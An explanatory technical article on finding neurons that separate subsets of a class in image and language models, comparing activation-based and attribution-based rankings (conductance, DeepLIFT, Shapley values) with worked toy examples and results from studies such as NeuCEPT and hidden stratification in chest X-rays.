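# Neurons that separate subsets of a class in neural networks

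## Classes, neurons and the differences a label hides

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Inception-v3, a well-known classifier for photographs, has 1,000 labels, including "goldfish". It returns that label for a picture of a single goldfish and for a picture of a shoal. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) ask whether the network reaches the label in the same way in both cases, and they report a neuron that is active for one kind of picture and inactive for the other.

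### From a picture to a label

Inception-v3 is a neural network, a series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, each later layer takes in numbers from earlier layers, and the last layer gives one score per class. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and (in most image networks) replaces a negative total with zero. The result is its activation on that input. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, incoming numbers of 3 and 4 give an activation of 6 − 4 = 2. Incoming numbers of 1 and 4 give a total of −2, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights on a large set of labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

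The score for a class is its logit. A function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit becomes the predicted label. The predicted label can differ from the true label, which comes with the dataset. A "class" is all the inputs that share a label, so its members depend on whether we use the true or the predicted label. For example, the pictures that show goldfish overlap with the pictures that the network labels "goldfish", but the two sets are seldom identical.

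In an image network, a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write the activation as a(x, p), a value for each image x and position p. To treat the whole map as one neuron, researchers have to reduce the grid to one number per image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, take the average over the grid, while Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, take the maximum.

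This choice can affect whether a neuron appears to separate two subsets of a class. Suppose a feature map has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, with a value of 10 wherever there are orange scales and 0 elsewhere. A single small goldfish covers 4 positions and a shoal covers 40. The maximum is 10 for both pictures, so the neuron appears to respond equally to them. The average is about 0.8 for the single fish and 8.2 for the shoal, so the neuron appears to separate them.

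The network's weights are fixed, so it carries out the same operations on every picture. But a neuron with an activation of zero passes nothing on, so its outgoing weights don't affect the output for that input. Two pictures can therefore reach a high goldfish logit through different sets of active neurons. The way the network computes its output on a given input is called a "mechanism". Vu and colleagues model it as a hidden variable that leaves traces in the activations and has a small number of possible values, one for each way of arriving at the label.

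### Importance, selectivity and variation within the class

People who look for "the goldfish neurons" may want neurons with any of three properties. A neuron has importance if the goldfish logit or the accuracy on goldfish depends on it, selectivity if it separates goldfish from every other class, and within-class variation if its activation differs among goldfish pictures. These properties are easy to confuse because one neuron can score highly on two of them.

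In an invented example, four neurons sit directly before the output, so each one's contribution to the goldfish logit is its activation times its weight. Half the goldfish pictures show one fish and half show a shoal, and each neuron has the same activation for every picture of the same kind.

| Neuron | Activation, single goldfish | Activation, shoal | Average activation, other classes | Weight into goldfish logit |
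|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Neuron A adds 4 to the goldfish logit for every goldfish picture and is inactive on all other pictures. It is important and selective, but it doesn't separate pictures of one fish from pictures of many. Neuron B adds 2 to the goldfish logit for a shoal and nothing for a single fish. Its average activation is 2 both over all goldfish pictures and over all other pictures, so a search for selective neurons would miss it. Neuron C is as selective as A, but its weight is zero, so it has no effect on the goldfish logit. Neuron D separates single fish from shoals perfectly, but it also has no effect on the goldfish logit.

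Some real networks do something close to this arithmetic. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer and compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages, so the weights rank the units by their importance to a class. Units that respond to dog faces and body fur rank as important for "Lakeland terrier", and units that respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces for "living room". Neurons further from the output have no single weight for each class, so researchers use attribution methods, which estimate each neuron's contribution to an output.

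Another way to measure the importance of neurons is to remove them and test how accuracy changes. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it still told one scene class from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this test. For the class "ski resort", accuracy began at 81.4%. Removing the 4 most important of the layer's 512 units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut it to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead kept only the top 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. A small group of neurons therefore provides most of what this layer contributes to recognizing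 the class, but the experiment doesn't show whether a floodlit slope and a village under snow depend on the same neurons.

For selectivity, Morcos and colleagues use an index borrowed from neuroscience. Take the neuron's average activation on each true class, let μ_max be the highest of these averages and μ_rest the average over the other classes, and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

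The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one class. The researchers then removed units one at a time and compared the damage to the network with each unit's index. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this relation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers.

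Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the network's loss over the whole test set, which can barely change even when the damaged unit is vital to a single class, as with the ski-resort units. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to a class mostly correlate positively with it. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's importance for the whole network, but perhaps a better guide to its importance for its own class. The selectivity index can't measure differences within a class because it averages over the class before making comparisons.

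Neural networks can develop neurons that separate subsets of a class, even though training directly rewards them only for giving all members of the class the same label. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained networks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 kinds of picture fall into 20 broader groups, using only the group labels. The group "flowers" contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips, and they found individual neurons that set one kind of flower apart from the rest. Across more than 500 trained models on three versions of the CIFAR data, networks with stronger divisions inside the classes also tended to do better on new pictures. This correlation does not establish whether a given network uses a given division to produce its label.

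Engineers also look inside classes to find where a network makes mistakes. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool designed with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook. It displays a table much like the invented one above, with neurons as columns and average activations in the cells. A row can be a single input, a whole class or any subset that the user defines. A layer of 100 neurons gives 100 numbers per input, which mean little on their own, but patterns appear when several rows are compared. The paper's running example is a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number, but it opens like a request for a description, and the network mislabels many questions of this sort. The row for the whole class of number questions hides the problem by averaging these questions with the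 easy ones, while a separate row for questions that begin "What is" makes it visible.

### What a good average can conceal

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed were very often cases without a drain. He then marked the test images for drains, and the researchers measured the network's AUC on each subset. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those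 without.

Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects patients doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network does worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same pattern on a second collection, with an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

The size of the gap depends on the model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of a newer medical network and found 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, another program supplied the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images they checked by eye.

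The gap alone does not prove that the network detects drains and calls them pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the drain cases have other advantages, since there are more of them and their labels are more reliable. A network can also do badly on a subset without using a shortcut. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are rare and hard to see. Subset scores show where a network fails, but finding out whether it relies on drains requires looking for neurons that respond differently to X-rays with and without a drain, and then testing whether the pneumothorax logit depends on them.

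### Entropy, mutual information and clusters

"Differs between subsets" needs a measure, and the usual one comes from information theory. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, counted in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

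Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Put a fair coin under a cup, next to a lamp. If the lamp lights exactly when the coin shows heads, it settles the matter and carries 1 bit. A lamp that lights only for tails also carries 1 bit. If the lamp is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and it carries 0.53. A lamp that is always on carries nothing, however brightly it shines. And if the coin has two heads, no lamp can carry any information about it, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

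Now let the coin be "one fish or many" and the lamp a neuron. In the invented table, neuron A is the lamp that is always on: 0 bits. Neurons B and D carry 1 bit each, although only B affects the goldfish logit, so mutual information with a subset cannot by itself show that the network uses the division. The two-headed coin has a counterpart as well. Among pictures that all have the predicted label "goldfish", the label is constant, and no neuron can carry information about it. The logit does vary from picture to picture, so a neuron can carry information about that. (With real activations, which take a continuous range of values, researchers have to estimate all these probabilities from a finite sample.)

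All this assumes that the subsets are already known. When they aren't, a common approach is clustering, which groups inputs by the similarity of their activations. The K-means method starts with K provisional centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns K groups even if the data have no natural groupings.

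Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran K-means on the pneumothorax cases, using the activations just before the output and no drain labels. Drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one, so the clusters came close to the radiologist's subsets. The method failed to separate out the images with metal hardware in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. These images were much easier than average for the network to classify, but they made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

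## How attribution methods rank neurons for a class

To find the most important neurons for a class, researchers usually score each neuron on every input in the class, add up its scores, and rank the neurons by their totals. Methods differ mainly in how they score a neuron on a single input. The score can be the neuron's activation or an attribution, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the output.

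### Activation and outgoing weight

For a class of n inputs, the mean activation of neuron i is

āᵢ = (1/n) Σ aᵢ(x),

where aᵢ(x) is its activation on input x and the sum runs over the class. ActiVis, the Facebook tool that shows one row of averages per class or subset, was an early tool for sorting neurons by this number. Kahng and colleagues sort the columns by the average for questions about locations, which makes it easy to spot single questions with the same pattern of activation. The averages are cheap to compute. The program multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix that marks which inputs belong to which subset, then divides by the size of each subset. This takes roughly as long as testing the model.

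Mean activation doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses a neuron's output. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight lowers the logit more as its activation increases. For neurons directly before the output, multiplying the activation by the weight corrects this. If the logit is z = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ, neuron i contributes exactly wᵢaᵢ, and the constant b accounts for the rest.

Neurons in earlier layers have no single weight into the logit, so ranking them requires other scores. The table below compares six scores on four tiny networks with output F. Scores that need a baseline use an activation of zero.

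| Network | Activation | Gradient × activation | Conductance | DeepLIFT | Drop in F on removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing: F = −a, with a = 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Capped: F = min(a, 1), with a = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold: F = max(a − 10, 0), with a = 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backup: F = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), with a₁ = a₂ = 1 | 1 each | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

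The capped network is adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), and the threshold and backup networks are adapted from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017).

### Gradients at one point and along a path

The gradient ∂F/∂a is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields it for every neuron. Gradient times activation,

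a · ∂F/∂a,

equals activation times weight when the rest of the network is linear. Otherwise it can go wrong, because the gradient describes the network only very close to the current input. In the capped network, a small change around a = 2 has no effect, so the neuron scores 0, although F would fall from 1 to 0 without it. In the threshold network the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1, about a hundred times the whole output.

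Integrated gradients avoids both errors by using the gradient at many points. Its inventors designed it to attribute an output to pixels. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and fades in the real input x along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. At each step it multiplies a pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, and it adds up the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend this to hidden neurons by counting only the attribution that flows through the neuron. They call the result conductance:

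conductance = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(∂a/∂xⱼ) dα,

where j runs over the pixels. Their implementation was slow, and Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it doesn't need the sum over pixels. Each difference xⱼ − x′ⱼ is the rate at which pixel j changes along the path. By the chain rule, these rates times ∂a/∂xⱼ add up to da/dα, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. So

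conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(da/dα) dα.

In practice, a program runs the network on a series of faded images, multiplies the gradient at each image by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous image, and adds up the results. In the capped network, the gradient is 1 while the activation rises from 0 to 1 and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2, so the conductance is 1. Conductance also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

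A second version fades in the hidden layer's activations instead of the image. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues, 2022) starts every neuron in the layer at zero and raises them all in proportion to their final values. These scores also add up to the change in output, but the two versions can give a neuron different scores because the activations follow different paths and may start from different values. "Integrated gradients on a hidden layer" can refer to either version.

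DeepLIFT, from a 2017 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, replaces the small steps with one large one. The user chooses a reference input, and the program records the difference Δ between each neuron's activation on the real input and on the reference. Where a nonlinear unit turns x into y, the Rescale rule uses the ratio Δy/Δx in place of the gradient. In the threshold network the ratio is 0.1/10.1, and multiplying it by the difference of 10.1 gives a contribution of 0.1. The ratios multiply backwards through the layers as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough. The contributions again add up to the change in output.

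DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Its Rescale rule also fails for a network that returns the smaller of two inputs, giving all the credit to one input although both matter. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to correct this.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested these scores on a network trained on handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the reference, reset them to their reference values, and compared the change in output with the change the scores predicted. In the second layer, the average error was about 146 for DeepLIFT with its default rules and about 255 for conductance. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while conductance took 564 with only ten steps. The simplest score in the test,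 the gradient times the difference from the reference, also had an error of about 255. The researchers warn against relying on this result for other networks, since one with more saturated neurons would probably produce errors like the one in the capped network.

### Removing neurons, alone and in combination

All these scores estimate an effect that one could also measure by removing the neuron. Let V be any measure of performance, such as accuracy on a class, and N the set of all neurons. The loss from removing neuron i is

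V(N) − V(N without i).

There are several ways to remove a neuron. Bau and colleagues set its activation to zero, while others set it to its value on a reference input or its average over many images. The measured loss can differ depending on which replacement value is used.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared this loss with the scores that take less computation, using 100 photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters (the units that produce feature maps). For each photograph, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and measured how much the logit of the predicted label dropped. The correlation between score and drop was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. In a network that predicts whether a review is positive, the correlations were 0.19, 0.88 and 0.99.

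So activation is a poor guide to how much the output depends on a neuron, at least among the most active neurons. The high figure for gradient times activation is harder to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Their objection is fair if the aim is to divide the whole output among the neurons, but someone who only wants to know what happens when a single neuron fails has good reason to use gradient times activation, which is simpler.

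Removing neurons singly has a weakness of its own, which the backup network shows. Either neuron can produce the full output without the other, so removing one changes nothing and both score 0, although removing both would bring F down to 0. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by testing each neuron in every possible company. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define the value of neuron i as

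φᵢ = (1/|N|) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets of neurons that leave out i, |S| is the size of a set, and C(|N| − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Switch the neurons on one by one in a random order, note how much V changes when neuron i comes on, and average over all orders. In the backup network, whichever neuron comes on first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a value of 0.5. This is the only way to divide up performance that gives useless neurons nothing, treats interchangeable neurons alike, and lets the values for two performance measures add up when the measures do.

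Computing these values exactly would require testing an enormous number of subsets. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its logits, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random orders of the filters. They skip combinations with so few working neurons that the network no longer functions, and they stop sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside the top group. When V was overall accuracy, most neurons had values close to zero. Removing the top 10 neurons cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random neurons made no difference.

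### From single inputs to the whole class

To turn scores on inputs into a ranking for a class, researchers sum or average them. Lundstrom and colleagues write the average as

E(i, j, k) = average of Aᵢⱼ(x) over the inputs x whose true label is k,

where Aᵢⱼ(x) is the attribution of neuron i to the output for class j. Usually j and k are the same class, for example the average contribution to "goldfish" over pictures of goldfish. When they differ, the number shows whether a neuron pushes pictures of one class towards the label of another. Sums and averages give the same ranking within a class, but sums aren't comparable between classes of different sizes.

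Suppose a class has 100 images, 50 showing a single fish and 50 showing a shoal. Three neurons (not those in the earlier table) feed the logit, each with a weight of 1, and the logit has no added constant (bias).

| | Each single-fish image | Each shoal image | Sum over 100 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 4 | 200 | 2 |
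| Logit | 9 | 9 | 900 | 9 |

Every image has a logit of 9, which comes from neurons A and B for single fish and from A and C for shoals. Neuron A ranks first with a score of 500, and B and C tie at 200, but A doesn't separate the two kinds of image. Vu and colleagues raise this objection to such rankings. A more elaborate score would not change the order, because the network is linear and all six scores in the first table give the same numbers when the reference is zero.

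The result depends on what value replaces a removed neuron's activation. If that value is the neuron's average over these 100 images, A scores 0 on every image. B scores +2 on single fish and −2 on shoals, C does the reverse, and all three totals are 0. Ghorbani and Zou use averages over images of all classes, so a neuron like A, which is active on goldfish and inactive on most other things, would have a low average and keep its high rank.

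Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a single image. A feature map may raise the logit at one position and lower it at another, so a net contribution near zero doesn't mean that the neuron has no effect. Researchers have to decide which label to explain, too. If they attribute the highest logit on each image, the goldfish ranking will include contributions to the "carp" logit from any goldfish images that the network misclassifies as carp.

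Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well class rankings pick out neurons that identify a class. They took sets of five classes, including five breeds of dog and five kinds of boat, with about 50 images per class. They used 30 images per class to rank the filters and train a simple linear classifier on only the top few, and the other 20 to test it. Pooled over four such sets, the classifier's accuracy with five filters was 69% when they ranked the filters by conductance, 57% by gradient times activation and 47% by activation, compared with 20% for guessing. With 20 filters, the figures were 88%, 84% and 60%. Ranking by contribution therefore finds neurons that help to tell one class from another, and the choice between conductance and gradient times activation matters more when the classifier uses only a few neurons. The test did not divide any class into subsets.

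### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison between what neurons do and how active they are. They studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they applied integrated gradients with ten steps to the highest logit and summed the contributions over the positions in each feature map. This gave them a table for each layer they examined, with one summed contribution per neuron and image, and they made a matching table of activations.

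At every depth, fewer neurons accounted for most of the contribution than for most of the activation, and contributions became more concentrated towards the output. Many active neurons therefore contribute little to the predicted label. In early layers, the neurons that raised the logit most at some positions also tended to lower it most at others, but this link weakened in later layers. Activations are never negative, so they can't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the logit.

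The researchers then looked for groups of neurons that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. They used only positive contributions, so the modes leave out neurons that lower a logit. They gave the autoencoder no class labels, but many modes corresponded closely to a class. In the middle layers, this happened more often than with modes learned from activations.

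To test whether the network depends on these groups, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched a class and removed the neurons with the highest weights in it. For the spider class "black widow", they used the two best modes. Removing 2% of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes. In general, they needed to remove fewer neurons when they chose them by contribution than by activation. This is partly expected, since contributions measure an effect on the logit that the removal is meant to lower. But it confirms that the scores, which come from gradients on artificially faded images, predict the effect of changing the network itself.

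The two measures disagreed most clearly in a second network, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The modes learned from activations matched the classes better than the modes learned from contributions. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the main activation neurons for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons carry information about a class but make the network less likely to predict it. The test was small, with six trials of ten classes and ten images per class, and removing neurons had weaker effects overall than in ResNet-50.

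Attribution is also slower. Computing contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 on one GPU took about 4.1 hours with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with a version of gradient times activation.

### Pruning and editing

Engineers use rankings to prune networks, removing the least important neurons to save memory and computing time. Lundstrom and colleagues wanted a classifier small enough for the limited processors on a spacecraft. They trained a network on photographs from a Mars rover in five classes and ranked the neurons in three of its last layers by how much each reduced the network's loss. Removing the lowest-ranked 95% in those layers cut accuracy from 91.6% to 56.7%, and retraining brought it back to 88.9%. The smaller network had about 4 million parameters instead of 58 million. The 91.6% is accuracy on the training images, and the full network scored 84.2% on new ones.

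The same researchers also removed neurons in order of their contribution to one class, "drill hole". After they removed the top 400, the network recognized no drill holes, while its accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same. The test set had only 153 pictures, but the result agrees with the "black widow" and "ski resort" experiments, which also showed that a class ranking can find neurons that are necessary for recognizing one class but mostly unnecessary for the others. Researchers rank the connections between a network's parts in a similar way when they look for circuits in language models.

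Someone editing a network may also want to remove a fault rather than a class. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces and makes more mistakes on Black women. They ranked its filters by Shapley value for this disparity instead of for accuracy. Setting the few worst filters to zero reduced the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy and no retraining.

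## Why a neuron active on nearly every member says little about differences

Someone pruning a network wants to know which neurons a class depends on, and a class total is a reasonable guide to that. Someone who wants to know whether the network treats one goldfish and a shoal in the same way has to find neurons that respond differently to the two. Vu and colleagues argue that ranking by totals is a poor way to find them. Their argument has four steps:

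1. A class-level score adds up activations or attributions over the class, so it favours neurons with high values on many inputs.
2. The neurons with the highest totals can therefore be ones that respond in much the same way to almost every member.
3. A neuron that hardly varies over the class carries hardly any information about a division of the class.
4. So the top of the ranking can consist of neurons that reveal almost nothing about such a division.

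A neuron that is active on nearly every member of a class can, but need not, reveal little about how the members differ. In the three-neuron example, neuron A contributes 5 on every goldfish image, so its contribution doesn't distinguish one goldfish image from another.

The extreme case is the class's own output neuron. On every picture the network labels "goldfish", the goldfish logit is by definition the highest logit. It would also come first in any ranking by contribution to the goldfish logit, because it is that logit. But knowing that it is the highest doesn't help explain how the network reached that label.

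This works best if we only ask which logit is highest, because the logit's value may well differ between subsets. The chest X-ray network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a higher AUC for pneumothorax cases with a drain than for those without. The pneumothorax score was therefore probably higher, on average, for patients with drains, so even the output neuron carried some information about which patients had them.

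### How many bits a nearly constant neuron can carry

For a neuron that is either on or off, the claim that low variation means little information has an exact form. Suppose the neuron is on for a share p of the class. Its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Let D be any division of the class, such as "one fish or many". Mutual information is the same whichever variable we start from, so

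I(neuron; D) = H(p) − H(neuron | D) ≤ H(p),

since the uncertainty that remains about the neuron can't be negative. The neuron can supply at most H(p) bits about any division.

A two-way division can reach this limit only if it splits the class in the same proportions as the neuron does. If the neuron is on for 95% of the class and the division is half and half, the neuron separates the halves best when all the inputs that leave it silent fall in one half. The last two columns of the table give the results for this best case.

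| Share of the class with the neuron on | Limit for any division (bits) | Limit for an even division (bits) | Best rate of correct guesses, even division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 51% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A neuron that is on for 95% of goldfish pictures is at best slightly better than chance at telling single fish from shoals, if the two are equally common. This is true no matter how strongly the neuron activates when it is on.

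A neuron that is on for only 5% of the class can also provide at most 0.29 bits, although its total will usually be low. The lack of variation limits the information in both cases, so picking neurons from the bottom of the ranking would be no better than picking them from the top.

This limit also applies only to neurons taken one at a time. If half the pictures in a class show shoals and half show single fish, ten neurons could each be silent on a different tenth of the shoals, which is 5% of the class. One of the ten would then be silent whenever the picture shows a shoal, and all ten would be active otherwise. Each neuron carries only 0.05 bits about which subset a picture belongs to, but the ten together carry a full bit. A layer can therefore separate two subsets perfectly even if every neuron in it is active on 95% of the class.

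### A high total with large differences

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a neuron with a high total varies little. If neuron B in the three-neuron example contributed 12 on each single-fish image instead of 4, its total would rise from 200 to 600, and it would rank first, ahead of neuron A at 500. It would still be inactive on every shoal image, so it would still provide the full bit of information about whether an image shows a single fish or a shoal.

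If a neuron's activations are never negative, its average activation is the fraction of inputs on which it is active times its average value on those inputs. A neuron that outputs 6 on every image in a class therefore ranks the same by average activation as one that outputs 12 on half the images and 0 on the rest. Only the second neuron's output differs between images in the class, and it may separate two subsets perfectly.

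If activations had a ceiling, a high average would limit how much a neuron's activation could vary. For activations between 0 and M, a² is never more than Ma, so a neuron with average μ has a variance of at most μ(M − μ). With a ceiling of 10 and an average of 9.5, the standard deviation can't exceed about 2.2. But the neurons in most image networks have no ceiling, so a high average doesn't limit their variation in this way.

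The examples that Vu and colleagues give from Inception-v3 support a narrower claim, that someone who looks only at the neurons with the highest activations will miss others that divide a class. Neuron 322 divides the goldfish class and neuron 305 divides the bee class, although neither is among the most highly activated. The examples don't show that the most highly activated neurons fail to divide these classes, which would require measuring each one.

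### Neurons that mark a rare subset

A neuron with low entropy can still be useful. Suppose that 1 goldfish picture in 100 is a drawing, and that a neuron is on for every photograph and off for every drawing. The neuron can supply at most 0.08 bits, but that is also the entropy of whether a picture is a drawing, so it carries all the information about that distinction. Vu and colleagues note that one variable determines a second when their mutual information equals the second's entropy, as it does here.

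Ranking neurons by bits of information can therefore put a less accurate neuron above a perfect one. A second neuron that distinguishes one fish from many with 70% accuracy carries about 0.12 bits if the two kinds of picture are equally common and equally easy to classify. It would rank above the neuron that separates drawings from photographs without error. Dividing each neuron's information by the entropy of its subset corrects this, giving 1 for the drawings neuron and 0.12 for the other, but only if the relevant subset is already known.

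A rare subset is also easy to miss. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class. If 1 image in 100 is a drawing, a random sample of 50 contains no drawings about 61% of the time, and a neuron that is inactive only on drawings would then appear to be active on the whole class. Missing a rare subset matters because its members can be the ones a network gets wrong, as with the subtle hip fractures that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe.

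### Neurons that are always on but differ in degree

The table of limits treats each neuron as either on or off, which ignores how strongly it activates. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 on every example of a lone fish and 6 on every example of a shoal is always on, but it separates the two perfectly.

Most of the evidence that real neurons differ in this way comes from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied several language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They use "neuron" for one coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next. These numbers can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, so it makes little sense to ask whether such a neuron is on. Their method, NeuronLens, links a class to a range of a neuron's values instead of to the whole neuron. The classes are labels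 such as news topics, so the evidence is about differences between classes and applies to subsets of one class only by analogy.

The researchers ranked neurons by their mean absolute activation on each class, a kind of class-level score that Vu and colleagues criticize. The rankings for different classes overlapped considerably. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the neurons in the top 30% for positive film reviews were also in the top 30% for negative ones.

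A neuron's high ranking doesn't show whether it is useful for telling topics apart. In GPT-2, neurons 480 and 675 both ranked in the top 5% for all four topics in a collection of news stories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Neuron 675 had the same spread of values for every topic, so it is no use for distinguishing them. Neuron 480 is of some use because its ranges for different topics were partly separate.

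Haider and colleagues plotted six Llama neurons, two each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The top pair separated the news topics best and the bottom pair worst. If neurons with high averages tended to respond uniformly, one would expect the opposite order, but six neurons are too few to establish a rule.

The amount of separation varied greatly across whole models. The researchers measured how much a neuron's values overlapped for each pair of classes in a dataset. The table gives the share of these comparisons with little overlap and the share with a lot.

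| Model | Dataset | Overlap under 25% | Overlap over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Articles in 14 categories | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT | News topics | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | Articles in 14 categories | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | News topics | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama | Articles in 14 categories | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama | News topics | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the overlap as "minimal", which fits BERT on the 14 categories but not Llama on emotions. One likely reason is that BERT and GPT-2 had extra training on these tasks, which rewards a model for separating the classes, while Llama was given only a few examples. Training on class labels does not directly reward a network for separating subsets of one class, so Llama's results may be the better guide to what to expect within a class.

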